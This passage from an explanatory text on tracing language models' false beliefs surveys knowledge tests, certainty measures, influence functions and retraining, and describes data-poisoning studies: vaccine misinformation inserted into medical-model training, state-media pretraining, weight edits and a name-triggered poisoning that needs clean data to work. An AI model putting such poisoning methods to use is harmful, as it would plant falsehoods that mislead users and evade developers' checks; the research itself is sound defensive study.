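They then looked for errors on the questions the models could answer. They put harmless text in front of each question, such as an instruction to be accurate, the hesitant phrasing of a shy user, or a story with spelling mistakes about two students who only need to pass a test. The models gave wrong answers to 4% to 6% of the TriviaQA questions they had previously answered correctly six times, and to 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. The new prompts also had one worked example instead of three, which may account for some of the errors.

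In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) start from a wrong answer and look for an equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting that produces the right one, which is useful to someone who already has an error to explain. If they find one, they call the error a *semantic illusion*, after the Moses question. If they find none, and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a *confabulation*. About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as thirty. A longer search can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on how often the model confidently gives a wrong answer and no such change would produce the right one.

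One correct answer is weak evidence, though. A model that guesses correctly one time in ten will produce at least one correct answer in ten tries 65% of the time. For the typical semantic illusion, only 17% of rewordings worked on the Gemma model and 13% on the Llama model. Rates this low are still informative if the question has thousands of possible answers, but not if the answer is yes or no. To find out whether a model has stored the fact that there is no seahorse emoji, it would be better to ask it several times for a list of all the sea-animal emoji.

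Persistent false beliefs create the opposite problem, because by definition they survive rewording and repeated sampling. These tests will almost always fail to find the correct answer, whether or not the model has it. Failing to find it is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks it, although finding it is good evidence that the model has it.

### Checking the sorting by steering

Simhi and colleagues needed some way to check that six answers had really separated knowledge from ignorance. They used *steering*, which alters a model's activations while it runs. They averaged the activations for a set of wrong answers (H) and for a set of correct ones (F), and then shifted the activations on new questions from the first towards the second:

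E′ = E + α(F − H)

Here E is the original activation and α sets the size of the push. They applied the push at the 48 attention heads (parallel units within the attention step) that best distinguished correct answers from errors. Steering doesn't give the model the answer to a particular question, so it should help mainly where the answer is already in the weights.

On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the models had previously answered correctly, but under 8% of errors on questions they had never answered correctly. This is good evidence that the two groups differ, but it is much less useful for diagnosing a single error. If the rates are 18% and 6%, for example, a successful correction triples the odds that the model has the answer stored, but a failed one lowers them by only about an eighth.

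### How certain the model is of the wrong answer

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways. The first is the probability of the answer's first token, and the second is the gap between that probability and the runner-up token's. The third, *semantic entropy*, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. By this measure, an answer is certain if nearly all the samples mean the same thing.

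They then set the threshold for certainty at the value that minimises the number of errors above it plus the number of correct answers below it, using a sample with equal numbers of errors and correct answers. Errors are rarer than correct answers on questions a model knows, so keeping the natural proportions would have lowered the threshold and made more errors count as certain.

The two measurements together give four classes:

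| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer stored | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Correct answer not found | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The category names can mislead, because "uninformed guess" includes falsehoods that the model memorised from its training text. Many ordinary false beliefs therefore belong in that category.

Of the errors made when the model held the correct answer, between 9% and 43% were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the certainty measure. These high-certainty errors tended to recur on the same questions. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the sets of high-certainty errors from two kinds of prompt overlapped by 41%, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. They are therefore unlikely to be just noise in the certainty measure.

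In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) had already found such errors using the story about the two students and a prompt written as if by a schoolchild. Between 10% and 40% of the errors exceeded the certainty threshold. Post-training raised the certainty of errors. About a fifth of the original Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the errors from its instruction-tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9. Errors from a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, had certainty as high as those from the 9-billion-parameter version. Methods that withhold low-certainty answers missed many of these errors.

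These errors overlap with the "delusions" that Xu and colleagues found hard to correct, which are wrong answers held with more confidence than the average correct one. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the model also had the right answer, so a delusion can belong to either of the high-certainty classes. They measured belief by token probability, by agreement between repeated samples, and by asking the model to rate its confidence or judge whether its answer was true.

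Larger models had fewer delusions, mainly because they made fewer errors. On TriviaQA, depending on the belief measure, delusions fell from 8–31% of all answers with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 6–18% with the 72-billion-parameter version. Their share of errors barely changed, from 21–78% to 23–72%.

A model can be confidently wrong because its training text repeated a false claim, or because it wrongly extended true claims about similar things. Xu and colleagues trained models on questions about invented creatures and added wrong answers to the data. Delusions increased, and they did so faster when the wrong answers agreed with one another than when they varied. But some delusions appeared even with no wrong answers in the data. Each of these had an average of 27 similar training questions, all with the answer the model wrongly gave. Removing such questions and retraining cut delusions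 from 0.7% of answers to 0.1%.

### Correct answers that repeated questions miss

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, have a way to look for a correct answer that the model never gives. They make a list of candidate answers and score each one. They then take every pair made up of a correct answer and a wrong one, and define knowledge of the fact as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

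The score can be *external*, such as the probability that the model generates the answer or that it replies "True" when shown the answer. It can also be *internal*, computed by a truth probe from the model's activations. If the internal score gives a higher K than any external score, the model has *hidden knowledge*.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. In 1,000 samples, it sometimes produced "Volvo" but never the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The generation probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of these pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

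Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. Measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with the internal score than with the best external one, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. The six-answer test would have classed all of these questions as missing knowledge.

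Choosing the answer this probe ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21% to 24%. Accuracy reached 32% when the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates wherever sampling had missed it. But truth probes can pick up cues other than truth, as the previous section described, and a good ranking doesn't show that the model can use the stored fact in its reasoning.

Probes need access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses only the model's answers. In the paper's terms, a model *encodes* a fact if it can supply it, without time to reason, when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. It *knows* the fact if it can also answer four ordinary questions about it. Two follow the order of the text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reverse it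 (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

In a test of 13 models on 2,150 facts, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34%. Letting these models reason before answering reduced the failures to 11% or 12%. Across the models built to reason this way, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and only 5% to 20% of those that were not encoded. That difference suggests reasoning mostly helped the models retrieve answers they already had.

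Rare facts were especially hard to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages, close to the 99.5% for the most-visited ones. But it directly recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 85% of the popular ones.

Given these results, a tester's first guess should be that a large model encodes the right answer even when it gets an encyclopedia fact wrong. For the smallest model, Gemma3 1B, ignorance is a reasonable first guess, because it failed to encode 85% of the facts. Models probably encode Wikipedia facts better than most others, however, since developers tend to give Wikipedia priority in training data.

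Calderon and colleagues found no significant overall difference between questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording and natural rephrasings, but reversing the question usually made recall harder. Someone investigating a persistent false belief should therefore do more than reword the question. They can reverse it, give the model time to reason, or supply the opening of an article that would go on to state the truth. They can also use multiple choice, though choosing the truth from a list shows only that the model can recognise it.

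### Having the facts but not using them

A model can also hold all the facts it needs and still reach the wrong conclusion. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors to strong associations from pretraining, in this case between short distances and walking.

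Researchers tested the idea with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, one question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and asks whether this is Albert Einstein or Edward Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether each scientist had won the prize.

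The error rate on the main questions ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. In 36% to 80% of these errors, depending on the model and setting, the model had answered both of the separate questions correctly. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses, since the questions were yes-or-no. But when the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the error rate fell to zero in six of the eight model settings and to at most 3.4% in the others. The models could make the comparison and usually had the facts, but often failed to use those facts to make it.

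More reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but barely lowered GPT-5.2's and slightly raised Gemini's. The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, so they weren't just picking the more famous name.

Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that, roughly, a model will give the shortcut's answer more probability if the shortcut is more common in the training text than the correct line of reasoning. But the proof assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two, and the prompt's effect is much of what needs explaining. They did not measure how often the associations occur in the training text, so their experiments show that models fail to use facts they have but do not establish why.

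Checking a suspected false belief means testing the premises as well as the conclusion. If a model gets every premise right in separate conversations but still asserts the falsehood, adding more text about those premises to the training data is probably not the best fix.

### Sorting 1,000 errors

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 wrong answers from one model. The tester asks each question plainly six times and measures how certain the model is of the wrong answer. If the six answers leave a question unresolved, the tester runs a second round with leading passages, reversed questions and time for the model to reason. The numbers below are invented.

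| Class | After six answers | After second round | Favours | Weakens | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, certain | 90 | 150 | A strong competing association; training that rewarded or drilled in the falsehood | Missing text; limited capacity | Contaminated data; deception |
| Stored, uncertain | 210 | 290 | Retrieval failure | Missing text; a drilled-in answer | Rewards for guessing |
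| Not found, certain | 250 | 190 | Contaminated or outdated text; a pattern wrongly extended | Deception | Architectural limits |
| Not found, uncertain | 450 | 370 | Missing or rare text; rewards for guessing | Often-repeated false text | Limited capacity |

Most persistent false beliefs will be among the 340 high-certainty errors, because uncertain answers tend to change from one sample to the next. After six answers, the tester would conclude that the model had stored the truth in 90 of these cases (26%). The second round raises this to 150 (44%). A tester who stopped after the first round might have blamed the 60 additional errors on missing text, even though the text was in the training data and the model had learned from it.

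The counts depend on what the tester accepts as knowledge. For example, a model might answer a question correctly in one wording out of thirty, and also when it sees the right Wikipedia passage. Kim and colleagues would count the correct answer as accessible. Calderon and colleagues would say that the model encodes the fact but doesn't know it, and all six answers in Simhi and colleagues' test would probably be wrong. Anyone making a diagnosis should therefore say which test they used. All these methods also rely on questions with short, checkable answers. A belief such as the one about baking cakes at 450°F has many consequences, and a model may store the truth about some but not others.

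Showing that the model holds the correct answer doesn't identify the cause of the false belief. The model can hold the correct answer when the cause is retrieval failure or misaligned training, and also when the cause is contaminated text, if it was trained on both versions. Giving the model time to reason may help distinguish the first two causes. A model that has trouble retrieving a fact should tend to answer correctly once its reasoning reaches that fact, whereas a model trained to assert the falsehood may reach the correct answer and still not give it.

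If testing doesn't reveal the correct answer, the model's training text may have contained only the falsehood, nothing on the subject, or the truth, which the model failed to retain. Asking the model more questions won't distinguish these cases, but searching its training text might.

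## Tracing a false belief to the training data

If training text caused a false belief, the model should hold it more firmly the more often the text states the falsehood relative to the truth. Removing the false statements from the text should weaken the belief. Networks with different designs should also learn it from the same text, but this test is less useful and can't identify the cause alone, because a statistical limit also produces the same error whatever the design.

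### How text produces a false belief

Suppose 100 pages in the training text answer some question, 70 with a popular wrong answer and 30 with the right one. The best prediction across those pages gives the wrong answer a probability of 70%. A chatbot that always picks the most probable answer will give the wrong one every time. Real models also use the surrounding text as a cue, so the same model may give the right answer when continuing a textbook but the wrong one when continuing a forum post.

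Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that is probable given the training text. Their test, *TruthfulQA*, has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. In most of the model families they tested, the larger models were less truthful. They attributed this to larger networks imitating human text more accurately, including its mistakes.

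That finding has not held up as a general rule. Most of the models tested in 2021 were plain text predictors, and post-training has since taught assistants to reject many common myths. In Ren and colleagues' tests, models trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs. TruthfulQA's questions are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training.

Something similar may still happen where developers haven't corrected for it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. A judging model rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and a favourable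 answer isn't necessarily false.

Frequency can also favour outdated text. A benefit rate that stood for ten years appears in ten years of pages, while its replacement may appear in only a few months' worth. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, and also described rules that applied in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A model might make the second mistake if most of its training text concerned England, though Full Fact did not test the cause.

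### Adding false text on purpose

Counting pages shows only a correlation. Researchers test whether a certain kind of text can make a model produce a falsehood by adding that text to the training data and comparing the resulting model with one trained without it.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on data containing false medical claims. In one experiment, they replaced a million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with about 2,000 generated articles containing false claims about vaccines, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the altered data. It produced 4.8% more harmful medical content than a model trained on the original text. Poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a good test score doesn't rule out contamination.

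Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese text. They compared three sets of Chinese documents: news articles scripted by the government, other articles from state-controlled media matched for topic and date, and a random sample of web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects. Because the other state-media articles covered the same events, the scripted wording must account for part of the difference.

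The answers changed on fairly concrete questions too. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, and so did a version trained on 64,000 web pages. A version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy. The effect spread to other languages mostly in proportion to how many tokens they share with simplified Chinese, so it was strongest in traditional Chinese, weaker in Japanese and weaker still in Korean.

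This suggests checking whether a false belief is stronger in one language, since that would suggest it came from text in that language. But a belief that appears in every language may still come from text in only one. When Slocum and colleagues planted falsehoods using only English documents, the models asserted them just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

### Text that labels itself false

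A lot of false text comes with a warning. Satire sites describe themselves as satire, and lists of myths have "myths" in the title. A model might plausibly learn from the warning as well as from the claim.

Slocum and colleagues tested this with their synthetic documents. In one version, a line at the top of every document described it as synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. In another, a longer notice also listed which details were untrue. Both notices reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified them as false, but they had still learned the claims.

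Labeling facts as false did work when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats whose system prompt said the facts were false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the trained model no longer held the belief. The researchers suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction helped less when placed above documents, which had no assistant to do the pretending.

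A page headed "common myths" may therefore still be the source of the false belief, particularly if its body states the claim at length without contradicting it. This doesn't mean that fact checks spread the claims they refute. A fact check argues against the claim throughout, whereas Slocum and colleagues' documents asserted the falsehood everywhere below the notice. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, who found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data.

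### Deliberate seeding, and what chatbots look up

Some people publish falsehoods hoping that models will learn them. The best-known suspected example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites, the first from April 2022, covering 49 countries in dozens of languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

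Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. Querying from Britain and Switzerland, they asked four chatbots 13 questions and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and counting some answers that flagged the claim as disinformation.

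Alyukov and colleagues also looked at which questions led to the 34 answers citing Pravda sites. Fourteen came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 from prompts they had modelled on obscure Pravda stories. Questions about widely debunked claims produced essentially none. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda sites because reliable pages on those topics were scarce, a situation called a *data void*, and that there is little evidence of successful seeding.

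The two explanations can overlap, since someone who wants to influence a chatbot has good reason to fill a void. The audit also mostly concerns web search, because the chatbots could look pages up. A citation to a Pravda site shows what a chatbot retrieved that day, but it provides very little evidence about whether the model had learned the claim from Pravda pages during pretraining.

The same problem affects most published audits:

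- In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots, which debunked them about three-quarters of the time. All six had web access, and the falsehoods had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, probably too late for most of the models' training text.
- NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 and found that they repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time.
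- An earlier NewsGuard figure had risen from 18% to 35% in a year. According to Ukrainska Pravda, a Ukrainian news outlet with no connection to the network, NewsGuard attributed the rise to chatbots that used to decline some questions and now answer them from live search results. An error rate can double in this way without the models acquiring any new false beliefs.

Anyone investigating a false belief should ask the model the same question again with web search switched off, preferably by running downloaded weights without a system prompt. If the falsehood disappears, it came from the search results or the surrounding software. If it remains, the model learned it during training. It also helps to check whether the claim first appeared after the training cutoff.

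The speed of a correction is another clue. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing articles on them, and recorded 39 major errors over five months. Some chatbots gave the right answer within days, often citing Full Fact. Developers rarely retrain a model that quickly, so those corrections almost certainly came from search. Other errors recurred after the articles appeared, which could happen if the model had learned the falsehood in training, its search missed the article, or it relied on a less reliable page.

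Models rely on less reliable pages. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable source and an unreliable one and told them to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. No model ignored it completely. When Reuters was the reliable source, the unreliable one still influenced 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Deleting pages from the training text would be the wrong fix for this problem.

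If a tester can't switch search off, the sources the model cites may help. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, when the untrained model accepted a false fact in the prompt, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. A falsehood stated without a source is therefore more likely to have been learned in training. But their training made models cite the prompt much less often, so this clue is less reliable for models that rarely cite sources.

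### Searching the training text

Once it is clear that the model learned the claim, the obvious next step is to search the training text for it. This is possible for open models such as Olmo, whose developers publish that text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that links a model's output to matching passages among trillions of training tokens.

The tool relies on a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. All occurrences of a phrase sit next to each other in such a list, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the range, as a person does with a dictionary. For a text of 5.93 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's main pretraining set, about 43 halvings are enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the steps, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates with a model's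 short biography of Celine Dion:

1. Split the output into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, find the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training text.
3. Adjust the ends of each run so that it doesn't break a word.
4. Discard any run that lies inside a longer one.

One of the runs it finds for Dion is "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The match shows that someone wrote those words, but they don't form a complete claim. Because exact search matches only wording, a search for the false claim "there is a seahorse emoji" will also return pages explaining that there isn't one, and it will miss every page that makes the claim in other words.

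Paraphrase makes the true source hard to find even when it is in the text being searched. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each renamed variable broke the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share.

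Looser matching can find more documents. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text, for long sequences of words that also appeared in articles coordinated by the Chinese state. They found matches in over 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the total), about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so searching for a list of suspect websites would have missed most of them.

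Searching the training data takes little effort once someone has built the index, so it is the natural first test. Researchers can compare how many documents assert the falsehood with how many assert the truth, though someone has to read a sample to tell the two apart. If the false version is far more common, repetition is a plausible cause. If the search finds nothing, the model may have extended a pattern from true text, or someone may have changed the weights directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes experiments that inserted false biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, which no search of the training text would reveal.

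### Estimating the influence of each document

A search returns documents that mention the claim, but some of them may have had no effect on the model. *Influence functions* estimate the effect directly. They answer the question of how some output would change if one training document counted slightly more:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ is the list of trained weights.
- f(θ) is the output to be explained, such as the probability of the false answer. Its gradient, ∇f(θ), lists how fast that probability changes as each weight changes.
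- L(z, θ) is the loss on document z, meaning how badly the network predicts that document. Its gradient, ∇L(z, θ), shows how the document pushes on each weight.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of how the average loss over all the training text curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the document's push into the distance the weights would actually travel before the rest of the text pushed them back.

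Removing one document out of n changes the output by about −I(z)/n.

For the 100 pages from earlier, suppose the model has a single weight, the log-odds of the wrong answer, and the probability p of that answer is 0.7 after training. Then ∇f is p(1 − p) = 0.21, H is also 0.21, and ∇L for a page with the wrong answer is −(1 − p) = −0.3. The influence of that page is 0.21 × 0.3 / 0.21 = 0.3, so removing it should lower the probability by 0.3/100, from 70% to 69.7%. Retraining on the remaining 99 pages, 69 of them wrong, also gives 69.7%.

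The estimate gets worse as more pages go:

| Wrong pages removed | Predicted by adding up influences | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| 50 | 55% | 40% |
| 70 | 49% | 0% |

Each influence is a slope measured with all 100 pages in place. As wrong pages are removed, each remaining one makes up a larger share of the total and matters more, so summing the influences underestimates the effect of removing many pages. If the chatbot gives whichever answer is more probable, it switches to the truth once 41 wrong pages are gone, but the summed influences predict a switch at 67. A tester who removed 30 wrong pages and looked only at the chatbot's answer would see no change, although the probability of the false answer had fallen to 57%.

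For a real network, H takes the most computation. With 7 billion weights, it has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers approximate it. Grosse and colleagues (2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They found that a document had almost no influence when its key phrases appeared in the reverse of their order in the question. This fits the trouble models have with reversed questions, and it means that a ranking of documents for one wording of a false claim may not hold for another. The formula also assumes that training has reached a local minimum of the loss, but developers of large models usually stop well before that.

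*Scalable gradient attribution* reduces the computation required. Its best-known form, *TRAK* (2023), compresses each document's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by random projection, then treats the network as a simple linear model. Averaging over several trained models reduces the noise. The method still needs at least one gradient calculation for every document considered, so in practice a tester would first use search to find candidates.

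It is hard to check whether such methods find the right documents. *TRAK* uses a benchmark in which researchers finetune a model on a set of short abstracts and note which questions it can answer only after finetuning. A method scores well if it retrieves the abstracts that express the relevant fact. But the aim is to find the text that caused the answer, and an abstract can express a fact without having taught it to the model, so a method could score well through good text search alone.

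### Retraining without the suspect documents

The direct test is to remove the suspected documents, train the model again and see whether the false belief has gone. This involves no approximation, but it takes too much computation to be practical for a large model. One run of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter version over its main pretraining text takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. One Nvidia H100 chip would need about 170,000 hours to do this at a realistic speed of 400 trillion operations per second.

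Two models trained on the same text differ a little by chance, so the tester needs several runs with the documents and several without. The tester also needs a control that removes the same number of documents on the subject, chosen at random. This shows whether the belief weakened because the removed documents were false or because the model was trained on less text about the subject. In the worked example, removing 50 of the 100 pages at random would leave the probability at about 70%, compared with 40% when all 50 were wrong pages.

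To save compute, researchers usually retrain a smaller model, repeat only the fine-tuning stage, or train a finished model on added documents, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama. If the model then adopts the belief, the added documents were enough to produce it in that model. This doesn't show that the original belief depended on those documents, because others may have been enough too. A small model also may not learn from a document what a large one would.

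Comparing models takes even fewer resources. Waight and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama 3.1, and Sutradhar and Roger found similar results when they trained Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on false documents. But these models all share one basic design, so agreement between them is weaker evidence against an architectural cause than it may seem.

### Documents that take effect only in combination

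All these methods are easiest to interpret when each document changes the model by some amount and the changes add up. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where that assumption fails badly.

Researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its replies contained only numbers. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German for 72.0% of questions that mentioned Michael and none that didn't. With Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, the figure for questions that mentioned Michael rose from 0% to 98.7%.

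The original 5,000 lists still had no effect when the researchers trained on them for as many steps as on the mixture, so longer training doesn't explain the mixture's effect. Training on twenty times as many of Michael's lists, with no others, produced at most 4.0% German answers.

Part of this effect depends on language models' ability to pick up traits from another copy's output even when that output looks unrelated. A second experiment did not depend on this. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from Michael for a bird's name, each answered with a name not used since the nineteenth century. The model took on a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names still in use, raised that share to 71.9%.

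Their explanation is that in Michael's lists, the task and the name always occur together. Training can attribute the German trait to either, and the smallest change to the weights attributes it to the task. Lists from other users show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. They express this as a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the name is

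L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists changing what the model does with the task and with the name, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, which Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, L is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and about 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same task (q = 1) added. Because the constants are illustrative, the close match with 72% doesn't test the theory. The formula also doesn't explain why Gemma learned German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones.

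Suppose someone tries to trace the finished model's German to its training data. Searching the lists for German words finds nothing. Training a fresh model on Michael's lists alone produces no German, so those lists seem not to be the cause. Removing the 100,000 clean lists makes the German disappear, so the cause seems to be those lists, which an ordinary model wrote for ordinary users. The tester would have to remove each set in turn, and also test each one alone, to learn that the behaviour needs both.

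Answering in German is a habit rather than a belief, and a persona isn't quite a false belief either. Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned small language models on data built for the purpose, so nobody knows how often this effect occurs in pretraining. But a false claim could become attached to a context in the same way. Suppose a few hundred pages from one forum give a wrong dosage, and thousands of similar pages elsewhere give the right one. The model might learn from the accurate pages to keep the wrong dosage for questions phrased like that forum's posts. Deleting some of the accurate pages could then weaken the false belief.

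### When the training text is closed

Nearly all the methods above require the training text, which the developers of the leading models don't publish. Outsiders can't search the text, calculate a document's influence or retrain the model without that document, so they have to use indirect methods.

If a developer hasn't released its training data, researchers can search an open collection and assume that the two are similar. This is reasonable for widely copied text, because most developers draw on public web pages. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX for Chinese state media, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extends the search to state media in 114 languages. But developers also filter their data and add licensed or generated text, and an open collection doesn't reflect those changes.

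Another method is to test whether the model has memorised the text. Waight and colleagues took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of Chinese state-coordinated media, gave commercial models the first ten words of each, and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, at least as high a share as for phrases typical of Chinese web text in general. This is good evidence that the models were trained on such text, but it doesn't show that the text changed their answers. A model can also learn a claim from text it can't reproduce.

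A tester can also compare answers that should depend on different training text, such as answers to the same question in two languages. When human raters compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and the countries differ in many other ways. Post-training can also differ between languages and could produce some of the gap.

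Waight and colleagues combine this evidence with the Llama experiment to argue that state media influence commercial models, and the combination is more persuasive than any one part. They acknowledge that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. An outsider tracing a single false belief in a closed model would usually have less evidence than they did. The developer could search its training data and retrain a smaller model without the suspect pages.

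## Testing for limits of learning and of architecture

A search of the training text may find no trace of the falsehood, or it may find hundreds of pages stating the truth. The tester then has to ask whether the model could have learned the right answer. The cause may be a statistical limit, which any learner given the same text would face, or an architectural limit, which a different design would remove.

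### Why error-free text still produces errors

Kalai and colleagues reach their result about pretraining by comparing two tasks, writing statements and judging whether they are valid. They divide all the plausible statements of some kind, such as every possible claim about somebody's birthday, into a valid set V and a set of errors E. The training text contains only valid statements. In the judging task, half the examples come from the training distribution and half are picked at random from E, and the judge must tell them apart.

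Any language model can serve as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It accepts a statement if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2·err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- err_judge is the share of examples that the model misjudges.
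- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements for each possible error. For one person's birthday it is tiny, since 364 dates are wrong.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that the judge would accept and the share of the training text that the judge would accept.

To see why this holds, suppose the judge wrongly accepts a tenth of all the errors. The model gives each of those errors a probability above 1/|E|, so they make up at least a tenth of its output. Suppose the judge also rejects 30% of the training text. If δ is near zero, the judge would reject about 30% of the model's output too. Hardly any of that 30% can be valid, because there are few valid statements and each one the judge rejects has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The two groups of errors therefore add up to at least about 40% of the model's output. The judge's examples are half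 errors and half training text, so its error rates of 10% and 30% average to 20%, and doubling that gives the same 40%.

The bound can be almost exact. If somebody's birthday appears nowhere in the text, the best a model can do when it has to name a date is give each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and err_judge is 50%. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's true error rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.73%.

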